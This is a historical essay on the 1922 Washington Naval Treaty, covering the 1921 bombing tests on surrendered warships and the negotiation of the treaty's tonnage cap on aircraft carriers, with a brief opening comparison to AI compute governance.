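# Why the interwar naval treaties limited aircraft carriers but not aircraft, and what this suggests for AI governance

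## Navies, aircraft and arms limitation in 1921

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It capped the total tonnage of battleships and of aircraft carriers that each could own. It set no limit on aircraft, whether they flew from carriers or from airfields ashore, and aircraft kept improving up to the Second World War. The naval case is worth comparing with some current rules for artificial intelligence, which count chips and computing power but not software.

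### Why the five powers met

The conference that produced the treaty opened in Washington on 12 November 1921, three years and a day after the armistice that ended the First World War. Germany's navy no longer mattered. Its sailors had scuttled most of the surrendered fleet at Scapa Flow, a British anchorage, in June 1919, while the Allies were still arguing over what to do with the ships. That left the victors to compete with one another. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes a three-sided race between Britain, Japan and the United States in capital ships, the term of the day for battleships and battlecruisers. (A battlecruiser had guns of battleship size but gave up some armour for speed.)

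President Warren Harding and Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes gave the opening addresses, which the Senate printed as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921). Hughes said that under a programme dating from 1916, the United States had finished one new capital ship and had spent over $330 million on fifteen more that were still under construction. That is about $22 million a ship, with much of the work still to do. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton 2022), a short history for the US Navy, says that Harding's predecessor, Woodrow Wilson, had proposed over fifty further first-line vessels in 1919, enough to overtake the Royal Navy.

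Somogyi and Blanton rank money first among the motives for stopping the naval arms race. The American economy had fallen into a deep recession after the war, and voters wanted military spending cut. France and Italy had war damage to repair, and Japan had chronic economic difficulties and lacked raw materials. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that the Japanese navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw a strategic gain in mutual cuts. If Japan accepted a limit, the Americans would have to shrink a fleet that threatened Japanese interests in the Pacific.

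The conference also covered disputes in the Pacific and the Far East. Sir John Salmond, a judge who represented New Zealand, described the two sets of talks in his official report, *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (1922). Only the five great naval powers negotiated the naval treaty. China, Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal joined them for the second set of talks because those four had territorial interests in the region. Hughes justified combining the two subjects by arguing that a common policy there would remove some of the reasons for building warships.

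Hughes reviewed at some length the earlier attempts at arms limitation, which had produced little but resolutions. The Tsar of Russia had called the first Hague Conference of 1899 to halt the growth of armaments, and it ended by declaring that limits on military spending were desirable. The second, in 1907, declared much the same. The passage Hughes read from the Tsar's invitation included, among other things, the complaint that states were spending fortunes on weapons "destined to-morrow to lose all value in consequence of some fresh discovery". Delegates at the Washington conference therefore heard on the first day that invention might make an armament obsolete, though as an argument for saving money.

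Hughes concluded that the powers should end the competition outright, since any programme that one of them continued would provoke another. He proposed that they build no new capital ships for ten years and scrap many of those afloat or under construction. The Spectator (1921) counted 66 ships to be scrapped, which by the American figures totalled almost 1.9 million tons.

### Why the capital ship was the unit of account

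To share out the cuts, the negotiators needed a measure of each navy's strength. Hughes said that the American naval experts had advised using capital ship tonnage, with smaller warships allowed in proportion. For cruisers and destroyers combined, the proposal offered the United States and Britain 450,000 tons each and Japan 270,000. For submarines, it offered the United States and Britain 90,000 tons each and Japan 54,000. Both sets of limits had the same 5:5:3 ratio as the capital ships.

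The choice of capital ships had practical merits apart from the experts' view of naval strength. The five navies together would have only seventy after the reductions. Each ship was very large and took years to build, so it would have been hard to add one secretly. Capital ships were also the main naval expense, and the governments' first aim was to save money.

The treaty still had to define tonnage, because a ship's weight changes with what is aboard. The text printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) uses *standard displacement*, the weight of water a ship displaces, measured in long tons of 2,240 pounds, when it is complete, fully manned and ready for sea. This includes armament, ammunition, provisions, stores and drinking water, but not fuel or reserve feed water (spare fresh water for the boilers). Because fuel was excluded,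 a navy that had to cross the Pacific could build ships with large tanks, and the oil in them would not count against its allowance.

A *quantitative limit* restricts how much of a weapon a state may have, by number or total tonnage. A *qualitative limit* restricts the characteristics of each unit, such as its size or armament. Capital ships were subject to both. The United States could have 525,000 tons of them, and no new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. At 35,000 tons each, that total allowed 15 ships, which is the number Salmond expected the American and British fleets each to have in 1942, when the replacement of old ships would be complete. The same calculation gives nine for Japan. Cruisers had only a qualitative limit, of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, so a navy could build as many as it could afford. Destroyers and submarines had neither kind of limit.

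| Power | Capital ships kept in 1922 | Their tonnage | Final tonnage limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 5 |
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 10 | 221,170 (metric) | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 (metric) | 175,000 | 1.67 |

Hughes had first proposed 500,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 300,000 for Japan. The final limits were five per cent higher, after bargaining over particular ships. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship on Hughes's list for scrapping, while the Americans could finish two more ships and the British could build two. The ratio stayed at 5:5:3, but it described the fleets' eventual tonnage. In 1922 the British still had about 80,000 tons more than the Americans, in ships that were generally older.

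The ratio also measured only part of naval strength. Captain J. O. Fisher of the US Navy pointed out in an introduction to Royse's *Aerial Bombardment* (1928), a study of the law of air warfare, that 5-5-3 referred only to battleship tonnage, and only among a few nations. Fisher's idea of sea power also included merchant ships, which a government could arm. Aircraft carriers were the only auxiliary type for which the negotiators agreed on total tonnage. They could not agree on totals for cruisers, destroyers or submarines.

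### How aircraft could reach a ship in 1921

Aircraft sent to attack or watch a fleet at sea could take off from a carrier, another warship, the water or land. Navies were trying all of these methods in 1921, and each made different demands on ships.

A carrier had a long flat deck on which wheeled aeroplanes could both take off and land. Somogyi and Blanton name six that were in service or under construction at the time of the treaty. Four were British: *Argus*, *Furious*, *Eagle* and *Hermes*. *Eagle* had begun as a battleship, while *Hermes* was the first British ship designed as a carrier from the start. The United States had *Langley*, a coal ship whose conversion Congress had funded in the 1920 budget, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. *Langley* entered service on 20 March 1922, six weeks after the treaty was signed, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's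 *H-Gram 069* (2022). Japan's *Hōshō* was also unfinished when the conference met, and France and Italy had no carrier in service. Of the five navies, only Britain's had operated a carrier by then.

Seaplanes had a longer record. They had floats instead of wheels, so a ship could lower one to the water by crane and hoist it back in after the flight. In 1913 the French navy fitted the *Foudre* with a forward deck from which seaplanes could take off, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-069-1*. In September 1914 a floatplane from a Japanese seaplane tender made the first attack by a sea-based aircraft, against an Austro-Hungarian cruiser at Tsingtao, the German naval base in China. But the parent ship usually had to stop, and rough water could prevent flying.

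A catapult could launch an aircraft from a ship that had no flight deck. The US Navy approved a design for a compressed-air turntable catapult in January 1921, according to its official chronology, *United States Naval Aviation 1910–1995*. The reprint of that chronology at HistoryCentral dates the first successful test to 26 October 1921, seventeen days before the conference opened, when the catapult launched a seaplane from a pier in Philadelphia. The battleship *Maryland* began routine launches in May 1922. As other battleships and then cruisers received catapults, the navy could put aircraft to sea on ships it already owned. Many capital ships had simpler equipment by then, and the treaty's scrapping rules list "landing and flying-off platforms" among the things to remove from a condemned ship, along with its guns and torpedo tubes. The aircraft were small and could carry only light bombs.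 They scouted for the fleet and reported where its shells were falling.

Land-based aircraft could use long runways, so they could be bigger and lift more than carrier aircraft, but they could not follow a fleet across an ocean. The US Army's twin-engined Martin bomber could take off with a 2,000-pound bomb and fly a few hundred miles in total, out and back. Bombers of this type sank the anchored German battleship *Ostfriesland* off Virginia in July 1921. Carrier aircraft carried less. The Sopwith Cuckoo, a British torpedo plane of 1918, carried one torpedo of about 1,000 pounds and could fly for about four hours at under 100 miles per hour, so its target had to be within 200 miles at most, and closer if it had to search.

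The machines were also unreliable. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (1922), the US government's flight research body, called a more reliable and economical engine the field's greatest single need. Designers still chose propellers largely by trial and error, and the army and navy accepted or rejected new types based on test pilots' impressions. The first all-metal aeroplane designed for the US Navy, a twin-engine torpedo plane, flew in April 1922 and proved unstable in pitch. Joseph Ames, who chaired the committee's executive, said that year that design had made little progress since the war because there was too little money for research.

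Estimates of how many military aircraft each power had are rough. The Salisbury Evening Post (1922), a North Carolina newspaper, printed figures from Brigadier General William Mitchell of the US Army's air service. He put the number of aircraft in service at 360 for the United States, 600 for Britain and 2,000 for France, with another 3,000 in reserve in Britain and 2,000 in France. Mitchell was campaigning for a larger American air force, so he had a reason to exaggerate the gap. Even so, his figures rank the powers differently from their battle fleets. France, whose capital ship allowance was a third of the American one, had by far the most aircraft in service.

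### Civil aviation

Organised commercial flying was about three years old. One of its first important services had carried British officials between London and Paris for the peace conference. Aviation Week (1921) estimated in September that about 1,200 aircraft were in commercial use in the United States and had flown 3.25 million miles in the first half of the year. In January 1922 it reported that American civil aircraft had carried 275,000 passengers during 1921. The Salisbury paper, which took its figures from the same trade association, gives 122,512. The lower number may leave out passengers who bought short rides from itinerant pilots at fairs and in farmers' fields.

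Those pilots made up a large part of the industry. Time's *Aeronautics Dangerous Gypsies* put the American civil fleet at 1,200 again for 1922 and attributed only half of it to established companies. The rest belonged largely to people who had bought obsolete government aircraft for a few hundred dollars each, so many American civil aircraft were old military ones.

European airlines carried fewer passengers but were closer to regular transport. Seven German companies carried 6,820 people in 1921 at about the price of a first-class rail ticket, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Civil Aviation* (1922). French lines carried 10,305. In Britain 31,803 passengers flew in six months, according to the Manawatu Standard's *Progress of Aviation* (1921). The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics wrote in 1922 that American commercial aviation had "made very little headway", and blamed the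 lack of airways, landing fields and federal regulation more than any lack of technical knowledge. The committee wanted the government to build up the industry, partly because a country with many civil aircraft would have factories and trained flyers to draw on in a war.

### The hull and the aircraft

The five powers limited the total tonnage of their aircraft carriers but not the number, range or load of their aircraft. Aircraft could reach a ship from a carrier, a catapult or an airfield ashore, and the treaty left them uncounted in all three cases. People noticed the omission at the time. Salmond, reporting to the New Zealand government in July 1922, thought the naval treaty a great achievement but regretted that, while it restricted the battleship, "it leaves unrestricted the growth of the most formidable enemy" that the ship might have to face. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics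 was more cheerful in November, concluding that without restrictions, military aircraft were bound to grow in relative importance in war, over land and sea.

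## The 1921 bombing tests and what each side took from them

Between June and September 1921, American aircraft sank a submarine, a destroyer, a cruiser and two battleships off Virginia and in Chesapeake Bay. The Army and the Navy disagreed beforehand about the purpose of the tests and afterwards about what the results meant. The most famous sinking, of the German battleship *Ostfriesland* on 21 July, came less than four months before the Washington conference opened.

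### The *Indiana* trial and Mitchell's case

The Navy had begun the previous autumn with the *Indiana*, an American battleship of the 1890s. Over three weeks in October and November 1920, it exploded TNT charges in the water at measured distances from the hull to find out how well the watertight compartments and double bottom protected the ship. Alfred Johnson, the naval captain who commanded the aircraft in the 1921 tests, writes in *The Naval Bombing Experiments Off the Virginia Capes* (1959) that the Navy also set off charges on the deck, while aircraft dropped only dummy bombs.

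Captain Leahy, the Navy's director of gunnery exercises, concluded that the trial showed the "improbability" of bombs destroying a modern battleship or putting it completely out of action. The Navy released the finding on 20 January 1921, according to that day's press report, *Can't Destroy Warship with Aerial Bombs*. By then the Navy was on the defensive. *The Army and Its Air Corps* (Tate, 1998) recounts that the *Illustrated London News* had printed two photographs of the wrecked ship in December. The Navy said that only 11 per cent of the dummy bombs had hit, and newspapers asked what those would have done if they had been live.

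Army airmen who watched the trial reached the opposite conclusion to Leahy's. The New York Herald published both accounts in February. A British bomb of 1,850 pounds, exploded between the two funnels, had demolished everything above the deck there and cut off one funnel. The *Indiana* had no crew aboard, so both sides were guessing about the effect on men. The airmen inferred that such a bomb would put the most modern battleship out of action, because fumes would kill men as far down as the engine rooms and the shock would knock out lights, telephones and gun control. In its report, the Navy described the damage as local and expected men inside closed, armoured turrets to survive.

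They also counted hits differently. A diagram in the Herald showed 251 bombs dropped from 6,000 feet around the outline of a battlecruiser. It counted 105 of them, or 42 per cent, as destructive, including bombs that fell in a danger zone around the hull.

Brigadier General William Mitchell used the *Indiana* results in testimony to the House Appropriations Committee in January. He said that aircraft could damage, destroy or sink any surface ship the Navy had, though he did not propose to abandon battleships "at present". He also argued from cost. The Herald's figures were $45 million for a battleship and $44,000 for a bomber, a ratio of about a thousand to one. Mitchell later told the Navy that losing a bomber would cost $60,000 or $70,000, which lowers the ratio to roughly 700 to one. Tate objects that the comparison also ignored the cost of air bases and how quickly aircraft went out of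 date.

Mitchell's supporters also argued on technical grounds that no ship could dodge an aeroplane and that anti-aircraft guns hardly mattered. They said existing bombs had been designed for unarmoured targets on land, and that bombs could be made large enough to defeat any armour. Naval officers replied that the *Indiana* was old, thinly armoured and at anchor, and that men had placed the live bombs on its deck by hand. They thought it practically impossible to hit a modern battleship manoeuvring at full speed and firing back. Josephus Daniels, the secretary of the navy, said that if Mitchell handled bombs no better than facts, he would be "perfectly willing to let him bomb me all day long".

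Besides challenging the battleship, Mitchell wanted to merge Army and Navy aviation into a single independent air force, as Britain had done in 1918. Johnson thought this was the real quarrel, and that the Navy was fighting to keep its own aircraft.

### The rules and the conflict of aims

The victors had divided up the surrendered German ships on condition that each power destroy or disarm its share by 9 August 1921. The United States therefore had targets for bombing tests and a deadline. In February the Navy invited the Army to join the tests, under naval command.

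Officers of both services settled the details in Washington on 10 and 18 May. The minutes, in the Navy Department Library's *The Naval Bombing Experiments*, record an argument about the purpose of the tests. Captain Kurtz of the Navy said that the main object was to learn the effect of explosives, not to try out tactics. Mitchell wanted to keep attacking with everything available. Captain Watts answered that this would suit someone who wanted to destroy a ship, but the Navy wanted to measure the damage. He said that a 2,000-pound bomb would sink a destroyer at once, and nobody would learn how many smaller bombs the ship could survive.

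The Navy's plan therefore called for small bombs first and larger ones later, with pauses for a Board of Observers to inspect the damage aboard the cruiser and the battleship. The Army secured the right to make at least two hits with its largest bomb. Mitchell asked for torpedoes and was refused. He also asked to move the targets from about 60 miles offshore to a site off Cape Hatteras, where the water was deep enough within 30 miles of land, because a bomber with one failed engine could get home from there. The Navy kept its site and stationed destroyers every seven miles to guide the pilots and pick up any who came down at sea.

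Mitchell asked whether a bomb that missed the ship but exploded beside it like a depth charge would count as a hit, and so halt the attack for an inspection. The question turned out to matter a good deal. Kurtz thought there should be an inspection but left the decision to the board.

### The sinkings

Accounts of the bombing differ in places. Most of the figures below come from *The Naval Bombing Experiments* (Johnson, 1921), an article published that October. The times for the *Frankfurt* come from *Aviation in the U.S. Army, 1919-1939* (Maurer, 1987), an official Air Force history.

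| Target | Date in 1921 | Bombs dropped | Direct hits | Time to sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *U-117*, submarine | 21 June | 12 of 163 lb | 2 | 12 minutes |
| *G-102*, destroyer | 13 July | 44 of 25 lb, then 44 of 300 lb | 21, then 3 | Sank during the second attack |
| *Frankfurt*, light cruiser | 18 July | 60 of up to 520 lb, then 14 of 600 lb | 10, then 2 | About 35 minutes from the first 600-lb bomb |
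| *Ostfriesland*, battleship | 20–21 July | 57 of up to 1,100 lb, then 7 of 2,000 lb | 16, then 0 | 22 minutes from the first 2,000-lb bomb |

The sources disagree on some details, but none of the differences changes the outcome of any test. Some are easy to resolve. The U.S. Air Force's *Planes over water*, a photograph caption, dates the attack on the *Ostfriesland* to 21 June, which was the day of the submarine test; the Navy's chronology, *United States Naval Aviation 1910–1995*, gives 21 July. Maurer counts 25 hits on the destroyer with the small bombs but calls four of them duds, and without those his count matches Johnson's 21. Other differences remain. Maurer counts seven hits with the 300-pound bombs, while Johnson counts three. The Navy's General Board, a committee of senior officers that advised the secretary, later reported that 69 bombs were dropped on the *Ostfriesland*, five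 more than Johnson's figures add up to, though both give 16 hits. The Aviation and Aircraft Journal (1921) reported that the ship sank in 14 minutes.

Naval aircraft sank the submarine on the first of eight planned attacks. The *Frankfurt* held out much longer, partly because none of the Navy's 250-pound bombs that hit it exploded. In its inspections during the day, the board found damage above the deck but no flooding until the Army's 600-pound bombs burst on and beside the ship.

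The *Ostfriesland* was a far tougher target, a battleship of about 23,000 tons that had fought at Jutland. The first day's hits did little harm, but near misses opened leaks, and overnight the stern sank three feet. Next morning the Army attacked with 1,100-pound bombs. The first hit, and the control ship signalled a halt for inspection, but Mitchell's pilots dropped four more before they stopped. Maurer writes that for the last attack the Army had permission to drop three 2,000-pound bombs and was to pause after the first hit. Mitchell told the control ship that his bombers would go on until they had their two hits, and told his crews to aim for the water beside the hull. They dropped seven bombs and none struck the ship, so the rule about pausing never applied. The ship rolled over and went down by the stern.

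Johnson reported the Army for disregarding orders. Years later he wrote that he did not see what else Mitchell could have done, since Mitchell had made so many public predictions that he would have been ridiculed if the ship had stayed afloat.

### How a near miss sinks a ship

When a bomb explodes on an open deck, most of its force escapes into the air. Johnson says that none of the direct hits on the *Ostfriesland* got through the armoured deck. The bombers attacked from 2,000 feet or less, too low for their bombs to gain enough speed. Johnson calculated that a 1,000-pound bomb dropped from 4,000 feet would strike at about 500 feet per second, and that it would need to fall from 30,000 feet or more to approach its top speed of about 1,100.

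The same bomb acts as a mine if a delayed fuse lets it sink before it explodes. Water is heavy and hardly compresses, so it does not give way as air does, and the pressure strikes the ship's side and bottom below the thick armour, where the plating is thinner. Plates buckle, seams open and the sea enters several compartments at once. A thin-cased bomb works best because it can carry more explosive for its weight.

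Both commanders understood the effect beforehand. During practice that winter, a 100-pound bomb fell fairly close to the minesweeper *Sandpiper*, and the shock passed through the ship's pipes and started leaks in its condenser. Johnson told Mitchell about it, and they agreed that near misses would probably do more damage than hits. This weakened one of the Navy's main arguments from the *Indiana* trial, because the percentage of direct hits was a poor guide to the danger if a bomb could sink a ship without touching it.

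### What the tests left out

The Board of Observers listed the ways the tests had favoured the aircraft. The ships that sank were at anchor and had no crews to repair damage, no anti-aircraft fire and no fighters. Destroyers marked the route, the weather was good and the bombers flew very low. The board still called the aeroplane "a powerful weapon of offense", because every ship attacked with live bombs had sunk.

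The *Ostfriesland* leaked all night with no crew to work the pumps or plug holes, and it was already low in the water when the largest bombs fell. A manned ship might have stayed afloat longer. But the bombs could also have killed many of its crew, and Johnson thought the targets would probably have been unable to fight some time before they sank.

On 29 June the Navy tried a moving target. Its seaplanes searched a large area off the coast for the old American battleship *Iowa*, which was steaming slowly under radio control. They found it and dropped 80 dummy bombs from 4,000 feet, with two direct hits. Mitchell had declined to take part because the bombs were not live. Johnson defended the pilots, arguing that the critics had ignored near misses, and considered the search harder than the bombing. Even so, the hit rate was 2.5 per cent in the only test in the series against a moving ship.

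The Army hoped to fill some of the gaps with the *Alabama*, another old American battleship, which it bombed in Chesapeake Bay in September. It wanted the ship in working order, to learn what would disable it as well as what would sink it, but neither service could afford the $450,000 this would have cost. On 23 September bombers covered the empty ship with smoke, burning phosphorus and tear gas. Six of eight 100-pound phosphorus bombs hit, spreading fumes over the whole vessel, and four of sixteen tear-gas bombs dropped later also hit. Four days later the Army sank the ship with explosive bombs. The gas attacks showed that aircraft could cover a stationary ship with gas, but not whether a crew with masks could have kept it fighting.

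Later trials answered a few of the remaining questions, but too late for the conference. In September 1923 Army bombers sank the *Virginia* and the *New Jersey*, American battleships about 17 years old. In a 1925 report, summarised in Time's *Direct Hits*, the General Board dismissed the result on the grounds that the ships were obsolete and motionless, with no pumps and no watertight subdivision. The board put more weight on the *Washington*, an unfinished battleship that the naval treaty had obliged the United States to scrap. In 1924 the Navy exploded three charges in the water close to its hull, each as powerful as the largest aerial bombs, and two more as powerful as torpedoes. The inner hull held, and the ship floated for four days with nobody aboard to pump, until gunfire sank it. The British had meanwhile dropped 114 bombs around their own target ship, the *Agamemnon*, from 5,000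 feet and above, without hitting it.

The board was helping the president divide money between ships and aircraft, and its members had spent their careers in the fleet or the Marines, so they were hardly neutral. Still, the *Washington* trial was good evidence that a newer hull could withstand the kind of explosion that had sunk the *Ostfriesland*. It did not show whether aircraft could sink a modern battleship that was moving and firing back. Aircraft first did this on the open sea in December 1941, when land-based Japanese planes sank the British *Prince of Wales* and the older battlecruiser *Repulse*.

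### Four readings of the same result

The Joint Army and Navy Board, a panel of senior officers from both services, gave the official American verdict in a report signed by General John Pershing and released around 20 August. The board accepted that aircraft with large enough bombs could "sink or seriously damage" any ship afloat, but held that the battleship was still the backbone of the fleet. JFK+50's *Do Not Prove the Battleship Is Obsolete* (2021) reprints the board's warning that darkness, fog or bad weather would make it much harder for aircraft to find a ship. The board recommended better-protected battleships, better anti-aircraft guns, aircraft carriers and the greatest possible development of aviation in both services. It concluded that aircraft would make defence more expensive, whereas Mitchell had promised they would save money.

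Naval officers who spoke to reporters were blunter. According to the Press' *Bombs and Battleships* (1921), they said that the tests had proved only what everybody knew, and that in war the *Ostfriesland* would have come through practically uninjured. Johnson's article in October was more careful, and probably the most useful thing anyone wrote about the tests at the time. He accepted that bombers from shore bases could sink ships 100 to 200 miles out. Beyond that distance aircraft would need carriers, but only the lightest machines could yet land on one, and they could not lift a torpedo or a bomb heavy enough to seriously damage an armoured ship. Johnson concluded that ships on the high seas had little to fear until heavy bombers could fly from carriers.

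Mitchell reported on 29 August that the problem of destroying ships from the air "has been solved and is finished". He wanted an independent air force, under a single department of national defence, to take over coastal defence out to 200 miles. His superior, General Menoher, disapproved of the report, but somebody leaked it to the press in September. Mitchell and Johnson largely agreed about the range of shore-based bombers but differed over what lay beyond it. Johnson was thinking of a war for control of a distant ocean, while Mitchell was thinking of an attack on the American coast.

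Senator William Borah of Idaho, a leading advocate of disarmament, took the argument to Congress. He said the tests had shown the battleship to be "practically obsolete", and asked why the country should spend $240 million to finish six more if aircraft and submarines could keep it safe. His argument for limiting battleships depended on having plenty of aircraft. The Joint Board, Johnson and Mitchell also wanted more aviation, for different reasons. None of the four concluded that governments should limit aircraft because they had become dangerous to ships.

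### Whether the tests shaped the conference

Delegates could easily have learned about all this before November. Dominion's *Chief Defence at Sea* (1921) reported the Joint Board's main finding to New Zealand readers on 22 August. In May 1922, the Admiralty's spokesman told Parliament that the American press had published the report the previous autumn, and he offered typed copies to interested members (Hansard, 1922). Britain and France had also carried out their own trials on surrendered enemy battleships.

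A careful reader of the results could have been fairly sure that a large bomb exploding beside an older armoured ship might sink it, and that bombers from shore could reach a couple of hundred miles. The reader could also have seen that the carriers of the day could not launch an attack of that weight. It was uncertain how a modern, defended ship would fare. The rate at which aircraft would improve mattered most for a treaty meant to last until 1936, but the tests gave no way to estimate it, and Johnson wrote of the future that "one man's guess is as good as another's".

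The evidence that the tests influenced the treaty is thin. They did not cause the conference. Borah had called for a naval agreement with Britain and Japan in December 1920, and Congress asked the president to seek one in the naval appropriations act of 12 July 1921, nine days before the *Ostfriesland* sank. Congressmen did connect the tests with arms limitation. In February 1921 the House Committee on Naval Affairs heard evidence on both arms limitation and the bombing of the *Indiana* in the same three days of hearings (*Naval Policy of the U.S., Including Discussions on Limitation of Armaments*, 1921). Tate notes that Harding sent the formal invitations on 11 August, when it would have been most damaging to the Navy for its battleships to look weak. The timing may help explain the tone of the Joint Board's report, but Tate offers it as context, not proof.

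Only one clause of the treaty clearly reflects concern about bombing. It let each power add up to 3,000 tons to an existing capital ship for protection against air and submarine attack, including thicker decks and bulges along the hull. The wartime record of mines and torpedoes would have justified the bulges even without the bombing tests, so the clause cannot be credited to them alone. The conference's air subcommittee argued against limiting aircraft mainly on the grounds that military and civil machines were hard to separate. Borah's argument may have made it easier for Americans to accept scrapping battleships, but Hughes still measured naval strength in battleships.

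The American antagonists did agree that the country needed carriers. Mitchell had asked for two with 900-foot decks in April 1919, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and the Joint Board now recommended carriers for the fleet. "We have none," Johnson wrote in October 1921, "and until we get them, there will be no real fleet aviation." When the conference opened a month later, the United States wanted to build carriers, which it then helped to limit.

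## How the Washington Conference came to cap carriers by tonnage

The limit on aircraft carriers began as a few paragraphs near the end of the American plan that Hughes presented on 12 November 1921. The plan classed carriers as "auxiliary combatant craft", along with cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It proposed limits of 80,000 tons of carriers each for the United States and Britain, and 48,000 tons for Japan. By the time the powers signed the treaty twelve weeks later, these limits had risen by more than two-thirds.

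### The first figures

The 5:5:3 ratio between the three allowances came from the battle fleets. In the summer of 1921, Hughes asked the US Navy's General Board for a "yardstick" for comparing navies. Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, recounts that the board chose capital ships and wanted ceilings of 1,000,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 600,000 for Japan. Hughes and his delegation preferred to stop building at once and set the ceilings at about half those levels. Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, drew up that plan with Captain William Pratt of the General Board.

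The plan let navies replace a carrier after 20 years, the same as a battleship, compared with 17 for a cruiser and 12 for a destroyer or submarine. Navies could finish any carrier they had already begun, and those below their allowance could build up to it. The Americans left the French and Italian figures for later because the war had disrupted both navies. The plan set no maximum size for a single carrier and no limit on naval aircraft.

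### The meeting of 30 December

The delegates spent the morning of Friday, 30 December on the size of cruisers and turned to carriers in the afternoon. By then they knew they would probably be limiting only the ships. *Air Forces* (1921), a cable from the day before printed in the Taranaki Daily News, reported that the conference's aircraft experts could not recommend any limit on the number of military aeroplanes.

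The press reports *Washington Conference* (Australian Press Association, 1922) and *Cruiser Maximum* (Auckland Star, 1922) describe the bargaining. Admiral Acton of Italy objected that the tonnage on offer would give his country only one ship. He argued that Italy needed two, so that one would always be in commission while the other was in dock. He asked for double the allowance, or 54,000 tons, on condition that no other Mediterranean power received more.

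Admiral de Bon wanted three ships of 20,000 tons for France. Two would serve in European waters and the third in the colonies, where the French thought aircraft would be useful for police work. Admiral Katō said Japan's figure was too low and asked for three ships totaling 81,000 tons. Lord Lee, who headed the British Admiralty, stressed that carriers were still experimental.

Hughes, who was chairing, remarked that the requests reflected the capital ship ratio. The committee then agreed on the tonnage limits, including a maximum of 27,000 tons per ship.

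| Power | American plan, 12 November | Request on 30 December | Final limit | Ships this allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80,000 | None reported | 135,000 | 5 of 27,000 |
| British Empire | 80,000 | None reported | 135,000 | 5 of 27,000 |
| Japan | 48,000 | 81,000 | 81,000 | 3 of 27,000 |
| France | Left open | 60,000 | 60,000 | 3 of 20,000 |
| Italy | Left open | 54,000 | 60,000 | 3 of 20,000 |

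Neither report mentions the Americans or the British asking for a larger allowance, but the 5:3 ratio with Japan explains why they got one. Once Japan was allowed 81,000 tons, the United States and Britain were each due 135,000. Italy received 6,000 tons more than Acton had requested, presumably because he had insisted on equality with France.

Hughes's remark was true only of the three largest navies. France and Italy each received 44 per cent of the American allowance for carriers, but only 33 per cent of that for capital ships. (Braisted mistakenly gives the same ratio for both.) A strict 33 per cent would have been 45,000 tons, too little for two full-size carriers, and a navy with only one carrier would have none whenever that ship needed repairs.

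Nobody at the meeting argued for a lower figure. The combined allowance of the United States, Britain and Japan rose from 208,000 tons to 351,000 in one afternoon, when only Britain had operated a carrier. Asked later in Parliament what Britain had given up, William Bridgeman, First Lord of the Admiralty, replied that the treaty had made Britain abandon four planned capital ships and no planned carriers (Hansard, 1926). For the time being, the cap was closer to a building target than a restraint. As Somogyi and Blanton point out, navies had already used most of their battleship tonnage and hardly any of their carrier tonnage, so the treaty encouraged them to build carriers.

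That may be why the carrier limit survived when the other auxiliary limits failed. Salmond describes how the talks on smaller ships broke down over submarines. Britain wanted to abolish them, and when the other powers refused, it would accept no limit on the cruisers, destroyers and other craft it might need to hunt them. The British delegates said that nine or ten German submarines at a time had tied down at least 3,000 vessels around Britain's coasts during the war. Carriers played little part in this dispute, and no government had to scrap one.

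### What counted as a carrier

Article VII of the treaty set the five totals. The treaty defined a carrier as a warship displacing more than 10,000 tons and designed for the "specific and exclusive purpose of carrying aircraft", which had to be able to take off from it and land on it. A battleship with a catapult therefore remained a battleship, and its aircraft did not count toward carrier tonnage.

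The 10,000-ton floor for carriers matched the treaty's general size limit, which only capital ships and carriers could exceed. In February 1928 a member of Parliament asked Bridgeman whether the total covered carriers of every size, and he answered that it included only those above 10,000 tons (Hansard, 1928). A navy could legally build any number of smaller ones until the powers closed this gap in 1930.

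Lee's point about experimental ships became Article VIII. Ordinarily, a navy could not replace a carrier until it was 20 years old, though it could lay the new ship's keel after 17. Under that rule, the Americans could not have replaced *Langley* until 1942. Article VIII instead classed every carrier in existence or under construction on 12 November 1921 as experimental, and let its owner replace it at any age. Britain had the most to gain, since it had four such ships, two of them unfinished. The article exempted these carriers only from the age rule, and their replacements still had to fit within the total tonnage. Somogyi and Blanton describe them more broadly, as exempt from the limits.

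Articles IX and X set limits on individual ships. The normal maximum was 27,000 tons, and no carrier could have a gun larger than 8 inches. If any of its guns exceeded 6 inches, the ship could have no more than ten guns, not counting anti-aircraft guns and those of 5 inches or less. Ten 8-inch guns would have been a powerful armament for a cruiser. In 1922 a carrier captain could hardly rely on a few light aircraft to keep an enemy cruiser away at night, so such guns were less out of place on a carrier than they look now.

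### The converted battlecruisers

As an exception, Article IX also allowed each power to build up to two carriers of 33,000 tons, provided that it stayed within its total. "To effect economy", it could use for this purpose any two capital ships that it would otherwise have to scrap. These larger carriers could have only eight of the bigger guns.

Converting an unfinished warship cost less than building a new carrier. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes* (1921) had reported in June that France planned to turn an unfinished battleship into a carrier for about 60 million francs. A new, faster carrier of the kind the Americans had in mind would have cost over 100 million francs and taken four years to build.

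The United States had six battlecruisers under construction, all on Hughes's list for scrapping, and chose *Lexington* and *Saratoga* for conversion. Warshipsresearch's *american lexington class battlecruisers* (2025), a blog post on naval history, reproduces a preliminary design for the conversion dated 18 February 1922, twelve days after the signing. It also cites a French magazine of the time, which reported that the ships would displace 30,000 tons instead of 43,500 and keep their 180,000-horsepower engines. Reaching 33,000 tons meant removing almost a quarter of the planned weight, and reaching 27,000 would have meant removing well over a third, so the exception probably made the conversions feasible. The two ships entered service in 1927.

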